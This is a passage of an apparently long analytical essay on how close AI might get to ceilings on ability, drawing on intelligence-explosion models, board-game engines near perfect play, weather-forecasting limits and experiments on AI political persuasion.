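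The reader's objection seems right about the top of the range. Low returns and historical precedent are reasons to expect progress to slow, but it could slow while AI is still far below the ceiling. The comparison with human learning is better evidence about the ceiling, because the brain shows that its own level of efficiency is possible. This supports a minimum for how much room is left to improve, but not a maximum. The experts' guesses are much better evidence that further gains are possible than of how large those gains could be.

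Davidson agreed that his range was probably too narrow, that a wider one would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely, and that the figure for a better learning algorithm was especially poorly grounded. He also thought that someone could substantially improve the estimate by spending a week on research and expert interviews. If he is right, that would be unusually little work for information about the ceiling, although more interviews would still mostly collect opinions.

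### Reasons to expect a nearer limit

Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett (2025) as doubting that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. A lack of computing power for experiments could be one obstacle. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the limited data available are evidence against a software explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers may be able to avoid this by learning more from small experiments. Even if they cannot, the obstacle applies to software progress on a fixed stock of chips and would ease as companies built more. It is therefore more a reason to expect slower progress than to expect a low ceiling.

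The equations are also open to doubt, because when *r* stays above 1, the simplest models produce hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad. It notes that real systems usually meet frictions much earlier, so their growth follows an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows when those frictions would slow AI research. The researchers think present methods might reach their natural limits by the end of the decade. Even if they do, the researchers expect the cost of a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, which would reduce a billion-dollar job to just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

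Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) adds a limit on speed. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, from seconds for changes to the software around a model to decades for a new method of making chips. If AI researchers can't reduce that time towards zero, growth can accelerate for a while but can't approach infinity at a finite date. Ord also lists several limits at which ability might level off, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. Flaws in the AI that started an explosion might also stop it early, so two explosions could end at different levels.

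A shortage of training data could plausibly keep AI from improving far beyond human level. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. Efficiency could then improve by many orders of magnitude while AI remained no better than people at some important tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly expects diminishing returns from extra reasoning in the real world, though it accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at theorem proving, coding and chess. It argues that AI has already absorbed most recorded human knowledge, and that gathering more takes instruments, physical work and human cooperation.

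This argument is stronger for biology than for AI research, where systems can test a change on a computer and see the result quickly. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore go a long way before the shortage of real-world data slowed it. If AI can direct laboratories and robots, the need for physical data may delay its progress without capping it.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) makes a more mathematical case for limits. It models discovery as a search through a fixed pool of hypotheses, in which intelligence helps only by avoiding wasted tests. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, random testing takes about ten tests per success and perfect selection takes one, so intelligence can speed up discovery at most tenfold. But the model leaves out learning about one hypothesis from testing another, general ideas that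 shrink the search, and planning ahead. These account for much of an intelligent researcher's advantage over a lucky one, so the bound may hold for routine screening but not for science as a whole.

The history of other algorithms is also a reason for caution. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a study of many kinds of algorithm over several decades. For large problems, nearly half had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had an average doubling time of less than a year. Some of those that barely improved may already have been near their limits, and others may have attracted little effort. AI training has been among the fast improvers, with efficiency for language models doubling about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that record can't show how long the improvement will last.

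### Which inputs researchers could measure

The returns to research are probably the easiest of the important inputs to measure better. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the feedback loop would fade. The estimates could be too high, because computing power was growing rapidly in the years they cover and some of its effect may have been counted as software progress. They could also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after training.

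Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden assume that it raises the pace by only about half, before accounting for any shortage of computing power, because researchers get in each other's way. With their assumption and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years and require software to improve by about six orders of magnitude, which is the most improvement possible at the low end of their range.

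AI companies hold much of the data that would narrow these estimates. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how much of the research AI has taken over, how fast algorithms are improving and what is holding progress back. A better estimate of *r* also needs data on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Ord would add the time each round of improvement takes. Companies could also test whether small experiments predict results at large scale, which bears directly on the dispute over computing power. Most of this could happen within a few years, though *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the standard growth equation doesn't show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth.

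Ability is harder to measure than efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines efficiency as research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, and capability as the share of research tasks it can do at all. A model that treats the two as interchangeable implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, at research. Ability also has no natural scale. Ord points out that progress in chess looks steady when measured in Elo ratings but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ability at a game can at least be compared with perfect play, but AI research has no equivalent standard.

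The ceiling is the input that researchers are least likely to measure soon. In principle, they could estimate it by tracking *r* as software improves and projecting where it will reach zero. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away and *r* is 1.7, Davidson and Houlden's rule implies that *r* falls by 0.17 with each order of magnitude of improvement, and each takes about two years at the rate they cite for training algorithms. The narrowest of the three intervals for *r* is eight times as wide as that fall, so a few more years of similar data would hardly reveal the trend. The steady decline is also only an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden allow that returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit. In that case, researchers tracking *r* would get almost no warning that the limit was near.

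## What chess, Go and Hex engines show near perfect play

AI has already reached the ceiling in a few small board games. The ceiling in every such game is perfect play, which a computer can work out if the game is small enough. Programs that learn these small games show how ability changes near the ceiling and how much warning an observer would get that the ceiling is close. Chess and Go are too large to solve, so although their best programs, known as engines, are far stronger than any person, nobody knows how far they are from perfect play.

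### How Elo ratings work

Most of the evidence comes as Elo ratings. Elo is a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the expected score between them, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player *i* has rating *rᵢ* and player *j* has rating *rⱼ*, the expected score of player *i* is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 0.76 points a game. A 400-point advantage raises this to 0.91. Chess masters are usually rated at least 2,200. The human record is 2,882, and Stockfish, the leading chess engine, is rated about 3,700.

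Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero, and ratings from separate groups of players are hard to compare. The formula also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and in some contests between engines.

### Small games with a known limit

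In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He used AlphaZero, a method from Google DeepMind in which a network learns by playing against itself and searching ahead. He saved copies of the networks throughout training and had them play about 700 million games against one another.

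An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 by 9. Jones set MoHex's rating at zero, so a network's rating measured how far it fell below perfect play.

The best rating achieved with a given amount of training computation followed an S-shaped curve on every board. With very little computation, the networks played no better than at random. Ratings then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation until they levelled off at zero, on a par with MoHex. While ratings were rising, a network with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of its games. Extra computation during play could also make up for less training. A network with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play equally well.

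Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. A 9 by 9 board therefore needed over 100,000 times as much as a 3 by 3 board, but this still took less than three hours on one graphics card. The gap between random and perfect play also grew with the board. Jones writes that it grew by 500 points a step, but the coefficients he fitted imply about 270.

Curves fitted only to the small boards accurately predicted those for the larger ones, and the error shrank rapidly with each board Jones added. This is encouraging for anyone who wants early warning of a ceiling, because small experiments predicted how much computation a larger one would need to reach it. But Jones did not have to predict the ceiling's height, because MoHex supplied perfect play on every board.

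Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar rise in playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago. They rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. In both games, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 220 points, less than half the gain in Hex. They could not explain the difference but suggested that the games or the network design might be responsible.

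Ratings also levelled off in Connect Four and Pentago, but a plateau alone would not show that the programs had reached perfect play. So Neumann and Gros tested the Connect Four programs against a solver that plays perfectly. For Pentago, they built a nearly perfect opponent by giving their best program ten times as much search and taking its early moves from a four-terabyte database of optimal play. In both games, ratings levelled off as the programs approached the level of these opponents.

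In Connect Four, the programs' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until they were within about 10 points of the solver's, close enough to score about 49% against perfect play. An observer without a solver would have seen steady progress almost all the way to perfect play.

### Diminishing returns in chess

The chess curve starts to bend much earlier. In 2013, Laskos measured how much the engine Houdini 3 gained each time he doubled the number of positions it could search before a move (listed in the *'AI chess' directory*).

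| Positions searched per move | Elo gained from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

A later experiment with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, found the same pattern, but the gains shrank sooner. A common rule of thumb among chess programmers was that doubling an engine's speed added about 70 points. Stockfish 8's gain per doubling fell below that at about 1 million positions a move, while Houdini 3's was still above it at 4 million. When Stockfish 8 had 90 seconds for a game instead of 45, it gained only 14 points. That figure came from 100 games, so its margin of error is probably larger than the gain.

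Returns diminish in both experiments, but sooner in one than in the other. This may be because Stockfish gets more out of a small search and so has less to gain from a larger one. Whatever the reason, how soon returns diminish depends partly on the engine, so neither curve reflects chess alone.

Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, ran a similar experiment in the late 1970s. He played versions of Belle that searched to different depths against each other, and found that the gains began to fall off above a rating of about 2,000. Thompson later recalled that he could not tell where the curve would level off. Engines have since reached ratings well above 3,000. Faster hardware accounts for only part of this rise. Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 3,000 even on a home computer from 1997, the year IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

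### How draws hide differences between engines

Most experts think chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. Engines draw more of their games as they improve, and also when they have more time. On one rating list, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, 31.0% of games were draws when engines had 4 minutes for 40 moves, and 37.2% when they had 40 minutes.

Frequent draws shrink the Elo difference between two engines. Suppose one engine never loses to the other. If half their games are draws, it scores 75%, which corresponds to a rating difference of 191 points. If 90% are draws, it scores 55% and the difference falls to 35 points. If 98% are draws, the difference is only 7 points.

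Engine tournaments start many games from positions that favour one side. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) uses more lopsided openings in its higher divisions because draws would otherwise become too common. In the final, the two engines play each opening twice and swap sides, so neither gets an unfair advantage. Even with specially chosen openings, *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 47% of the games in that season's final were draws. For the next season's final, the organisers had engines analyse each candidate opening for seven to ten minutes, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025).

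The choice of openings can decide whether one engine looks better than another. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a 100-game match between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas. The organisers had arranged the openings from the most balanced to the least. After 70 games, each engine had won five. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three, a score that implies a rating advantage of about 70 points.

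With only twelve decisive games, two equal engines would produce a split at least that favourable to Stockfish about 7% of the time. But Stockfish had also pulled away late in the previous season's final. Stockfish's developers caution that the choice of openings affects the measured difference between engines, and that measuring it accurately at this level usually takes tens of thousands of games.

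### Guesses at the rating of perfect chess

Most published guesses put the rating of a perfect chess player between 3,500 and 4,000, with several in the upper part of that range. These guesses have a weak basis.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan tried to calculate the rating of perfect play from the quality of players' moves. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* (2012), he used an engine to estimate the average error per move at each human rating. The error fell roughly in a straight line as ratings rose, and the line reached zero at a rating of 3,571. Regan thought this reasonable because a 2,800 player who could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent would score 1%, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 800 points.

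Engines soon passed that level. By the time of Regan's *A Strange Horizon* (2019), some had ratings above 3,500, yet a straight line fitted to his new, much larger data set reached zero error below 3,300. If that were right, existing engines would be better than perfect. A curve reached zero error near 3,500. Regan had some reason to prefer the curve, because the share of moves on which players agreed with the engine also followed a curve as ratings rose, and his fuller model already put perfect play at 3,475. But he left open which fit was correct, and he suspected that his method stopped distinguishing between players at around 3,000 to 3,100.

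Regan estimates the rating limit differently in his later seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, could score at least 25% against any opponent. No player could then be more than about 200 points above it, which puts the limit in the 3,800s. The argument is sound if the 25% is right, but nobody can test that figure without a perfect opponent. If Stockfish could score only 10%, the limit would be about 380 points above it.

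Others have used draws to estimate the limit. In the forum discussion *Doubling of time control* (2016), Laskos estimated that an engine rated 3,700 to 3,800 Elo would gain nothing from twice as much time and would draw every game against itself. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) proposes a limit of about 4,000, arguing that a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. This is a reason to expect a limit, but he doesn't calculate where it is. One of his readers had calculated a limit of about 3,800 from draw rates around 2010 and now thinks 3,700 is more accurate.

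Similar data can give a very different answer. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to draw rates, and it reached 100% only at a rating of about 5,200. Extending the gains from deeper search to the length of a whole game gives almost 6,900, but this assumes that the gains never diminish, and they did diminish in the Houdini and Stockfish experiments.

It is also unclear which perfect player the rating would describe. A player that never turns a draw into a loss is perfect in the sense used in game theory, even if it picks at random among the moves that keep the draw. Such a player might draw constantly against opponents that Stockfish would beat. Another perfect player might always choose the drawing move that is hardest to answer, and so win far more often and have a much higher rating.

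Existing engines still make mistakes. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated its position as almost certainly winning, but Leela had found a way to build a fortress, a position the stronger side cannot break into. They drew after 132 moves. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a fortress that any human player would recognise as a draw, but that Stockfish evaluates as a win because it has extra pieces. Such positions are rare. A reader of that essay notes that teaching Stockfish to recognise them has not improved its results enough to justify the added complexity, so the engine can be blatantly wrong about some positions without losing many rating points.

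### Games played with missing pieces

Chess players can even out a mismatch by giving odds, which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game. Engines and people are too far apart for ordinary games to reveal much, but giving odds makes it possible to compare them again.

Ted Sanders used chess handicaps to argue that superhuman ability has limits. In *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence), he put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. By those estimates, AlphaZero should play at about 1,500 without its queen, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably.

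An amateur rated about 1,100 tried something similar in 2023 against Stockfish 14. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten, mainly by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. When it played without its two bishops, he won two games out of four. Removing one rook helped him much less, because a rook does little until late in the game. With that handicap, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. He had no chance when Stockfish was missing only a knight.

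But Stockfish was not designed for these games. Its search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as it would itself, so in a lost position it does little to favor the moves that a person would find most confusing. Volunteers working with Leela first adjusted a setting called contempt, which makes the engine's search assume a weaker opponent. They then trained networks for particular odds, which proved much stronger, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

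An engine's first large success against a grandmaster in a longer game was at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the engine won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds a move. The best earlier record at that speed was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in its three matches against grandmasters.

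Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, later played three matches at faster speeds, which Kaufman summarises in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The most demanding slow-game test came in November 2025, when players at a club in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results and compares them with those of blitz games, which last only a few minutes.

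| Missing from Leela's side | Speed | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Classical | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

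In Jerusalem, Leela played up to 12 games at once on one home computer and moved at blitz speed, while its opponents could take their time and were playing for prize money. Many of them were young and probably better than their ratings, which would make Leela's result more impressive. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine.

Time still made a large difference. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz against the top grandmasters but only 2,321 in the classical games. Most of this gap of about 600 points comes from people having longer to think.

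Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead of the engine over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponents without one knight. It scored over 86% in about 300 games against strong players who had three minutes each, so the organiser allowed an extra second per move. More than 400 games later, the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. No other grandmaster had come close to an even score. A second challenge, in which Leela gave up both knights, opened in March 2026.

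These results overturn the old assumption that a master with an extra rook must beat any engine in a slow game, and Sanders's estimate that an engine without its queen would play at about 1,500. In blitz, a person now needs to be near international master strength, about 2,400, to break even against Leela when it starts without its queen.

Sanders's conclusion has held up better than his arithmetic. If longer games lower Leela's rating as much at queen odds as at rook odds, it would play at about 1,800 in a classical game at queen odds, and a grandmaster should still win easily. Leela's developers estimate that in a classical match it would be even with a player rated about 2,400 when it gives up a rook, and about 2,600 when it gives up a knight. By those estimates, the world's best players should still win slow matches at either handicap. The amateur's results against Stockfish are also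 still valid, but they do not show that a player of his strength could beat an engine trained to give odds.

Engine performance has a different limit in odds games than in ordinary chess. A side that starts without its queen loses against perfect play, so game theory gives no reason to prefer one losing move to another. The engine's success depends on how well it exploits its opponent's mistakes. Leela's developers expect much faster progress at this than is still possible in standard chess.

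### New openings and unexpected defeats in Go

Engines have changed human ideas more in Go than in chess. Sanders pointed out that AlphaZero rediscovered chess openings that people had used for centuries. One reader replied that Go engines play openings that experts had thought bad, such as an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point, and that human players have since adopted them. Centuries of expert agreement had not brought Go players close to the best way to start a game.

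A stronger Go player can give a handicap by letting the opponent place extra stones before play begins. With a large enough handicap, people beat the best engines. They would need at least as large a handicap against perfect play, but nobody can calculate its size because the full-sized game is unsolved.

People have also beaten top engines without a handicap. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines, and human players then beat KataGo by copying the program's style. KataGo's rating came mostly from games against opponents that did not look for those weaknesses, so its results against such opponents could have levelled off while its play was still far from perfect.

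### Telling three kinds of plateau apart

A curve of playing strength can flatten because the players have reached perfect play. It can also flatten because the measure no longer registers real differences, as happens when engines draw almost every game, or because more computation no longer improves play with the current method, although a different approach would.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in the board games Oware and checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size, beyond which they played worse. Oware is a clear case of a method reaching its limit before perfect play, because networks trained with different settings got higher ratings. Neumann and Gros think the larger networks devoted too much of their capacity to positions near the end of the game, which come up often in both games but matter less than earlier ones.

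The most direct test is to compare the players with a solver, as in Hex and Connect Four. If there is no solver, an observer can test the measure by giving the same players lopsided openings, handicaps or opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses. To test the method, the observer can change how the players learn or search while keeping the contest the same.

| What is exhausted | New contest, same players | New method, same contest | Example |
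|---|---|---|---|
| The game | Players still score evenly | No improvement | Connect Four |
| The measure | Differences appear | Real improvement may not register | Chess from balanced openings |
| The method | Weaknesses may appear | Ratings rise | Oware |

New methods are more informative when they raise the ratings, because that shows the game was not exhausted. If several fail, perfect play becomes more likely, but perhaps nobody has found the right method yet. Ratings can also level off for more than one reason at once. Lopsided openings reveal differences between chess engines that balanced openings conceal, so the ordinary measure is at least partly exhausted. Whether chess itself is also nearly exhausted depends on an untested estimate like Regan's 25%.

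Changing the contest is usually quicker than changing the method. TCEC separated Stockfish from Leela within a single match just by using a different set of openings. The volunteers who taught Leela to give odds spent about a year adjusting its settings, and they discovered how much stronger it could become only after they began training special networks.

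## What limits in narrow fields say about general ability

Outside games, researchers rarely have a perfect player to compare an AI system with. In a few fields, though, they have been able to test a proposed limit, and work with AI has since cast doubt on the limits proposed for weather forecasting and political persuasion. Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead, and in 2024 a team studying political persuasion reported that language models were close to a ceiling on persuasiveness.

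### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Small errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a theoretical reason for such a limit, the butterfly effect.

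If forecast errors always doubled every five days, there would be no limit to how far ahead a forecaster could predict. Each time the forecaster halved the error in the starting measurements, the forecast would extend by another five days, though each halving would require more precision than the last. But Lorenz argued that the smallest errors grow fastest. If, for example, each halving added only half as many days as the one before, the gains would be 5 days, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and no amount of precision would add more than ten days in total.

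Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter for estimating the limit. Models that include them give slightly longer limits. One study found that cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In some simulations, the limit is 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Their forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns are useful for about nine days. Vonich and Hakim wanted to know how much longer forecasts could stay useful with better starting conditions. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, because researchers can calculate how any change in its input would alter its errors. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's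 forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and each improved by at least 77%. Vonich and Hakim then fitted 61 of the forecasts over 32 days. These stayed useful for 27.5 days, about three times as long as an ordinary AI forecast, and had detectable skill until day 33.

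No forecaster could have made these predictions, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in weather measurements, so they could have brought the starting conditions closer to the truth, but they could also have cancelled out GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of the difference has technical causes, such as Pangu-Weather's inability to use all the adjusted data. Still, in their earlier study of a single heatwave, the two models had gained about equally.

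AI weather models may also be poorly suited to testing the butterfly effect, because they don't reproduce it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the effect is missing because the models' training data leave out small, fast processes. They trained AI models on a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them well. Models trained on the full data developed something like the butterfly effect and predicted the slow variables about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days.

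Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn the average effect of small processes without inheriting the errors that come from simulating them. Such a model can make better forecasts, but we can't use it to determine how much a small disturbance would change the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small disturbances may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't go that far, but they think theories of predictability should be reexamined and warn that an AI model isn't wrong just because its results differ from those of a physics-based one.

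The hindcasts are a reason to doubt that two weeks is a firm limit on forecasting large-scale weather. They are much weaker evidence that anyone will ever forecast a month ahead, since that would require finding the right starting conditions without knowing the outcome. After sixty years of research, meteorologists agree that the atmosphere is chaotic but still disagree about where the limit lies.

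An older limit in the same field has been completely overcome, because it applied only to one method. Researchers once estimated that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. They assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn a general rule for how the weather changes and can apply what they learn in one region to another, so forty years of records were enough.

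### The persuasion ceiling that did not last

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write messages of about 200 words on ten American political issues. They showed the messages to some of their 25,982 participants and compared these readers' opinions with those of participants who read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Making a model ten times larger added about 2.9 points, but the largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

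A curve like this has diminishing returns but no ceiling, like a forecast that gains five days each time the error is halved. The team predicted an "imminent ceiling" at about 12 points because larger models seemed to be more persuasive only because they were better at writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. Once the team adjusted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness, and the best models already had full marks. But any competent writer would get full marks on such a test, and some competent writers are more persuasive than others, so full marks don't show that models have reached a limit on persuasion.

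The team had warned that conversation, better prompts or special training might raise the limit on persuasiveness. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), restricts the claim to single messages and concludes only that larger models "may not much increase" the persuasiveness of those messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) then tested most of these possibilities on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. The team also trained a second model to choose, from at least a dozen possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive.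 This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model.

Size still helped, but less. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. The team estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add slightly less than that.

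*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people with a talent for persuasion and a financial incentive to win. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
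| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. AI also did better at raising money, persuading people to give an extra 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with an extra 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

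AI's average effect on opinion in these experiments was 13 to 14 points, above the ceiling of about 12 estimated in 2024. The two figures come from different countries and comparison groups, so the gap between them means little. But the earlier estimate was for single messages from models without special training, so nobody should have used it as a limit on AI persuasion in general.

The 2026 experiments also showed that AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. Under those limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted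 persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

The best debaters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in a few short messages. Or the AI, which was instructed to rely on facts, may have used a strategy that works better in long messages than in short ones. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The amount of text an AI can usefully send is also limited, because people can read only so fast. AI was already sending about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, at 294 words a reply.

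When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A small lasting effect can still decide a close election, so AI could give its users a lot of power even if there is a low limit on how far it can move each person.

### The argument from narrow fields to general ability

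Ted Sanders extended his argument about chess to general AI in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*. The laws of physics apply to every mind, so a superintelligent engineer would still have to get energy from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, and its engines would have the same efficiency limits as ours. To design a fusion power plant, it would have to run imperfect simulations and then do experiments, as people do, though it would probably learn more from each one. Weather forecasting supports his argument. If the atmosphere amplifies errors too small for anyone to measure, a more intelligent forecaster will still lack the information it needs.

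Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, replied that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in fields that are more complicated and less well understood. A superintelligence could do no better at tic-tac-toe than a short computer program. At the other extreme, he thought 21st-century Russia could easily conquer all of 11th-century Earth, even though both populations are the same species. He placed chess between these extremes but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

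Other readers developed the same idea. One suggested comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, which allow progressively more strategies. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe doesn't surprise people, and engines have overturned more human ideas in Go than in chess. If this trend extends beyond games, then games understate how far AI could surpass people in the wider world. Another reader argued that AlphaZero found no shortcuts in chess because there are none, but that living things prove the real world contains molecular machinery far beyond anything people can build.

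A sceptical reader thought it just as likely that intelligence runs into diminishing returns sooner in complex settings. In this reader's view, Russia would win because of its economy and weapons, and two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not conquer the 11th century.

The sceptic is right about that example, which compares accumulated tools and knowledge much more than intelligence, though a more intelligent system might accumulate tools faster. Weather and persuasion also fit the sceptic's view better than Yudkowsky's. Both are far more complicated than chess, yet AI has not made useful weather forecasts a month ahead and leads expert persuaders by only a few points. But these are only two fields, and AI has had much less time to improve at persuasion than at chess.

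General ability also includes choosing which problem to solve. A farmer who can't find out whether it will rain in three weeks can build a reservoir. When there are several ways to reach a goal, the one with the most room for improvement matters most, and ceilings on the others may be irrelevant. But if the goal requires a series of steps, the hardest step can hold up the whole project, as slow experiments might hold up Sanders's fusion plant. Low ceilings in narrow fields are therefore most informative about projects where the limited step is unavoidable. Much of the disagreement between Sanders and Yudkowsky is about how many dangerous uses of AI are like that.

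### A poor record and a biased sample

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) noted that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion and that backgammon programs took about two. She reasoned that if most narrow systems cross the range of human ability slowly, general AI will probably take some time to cross it too.

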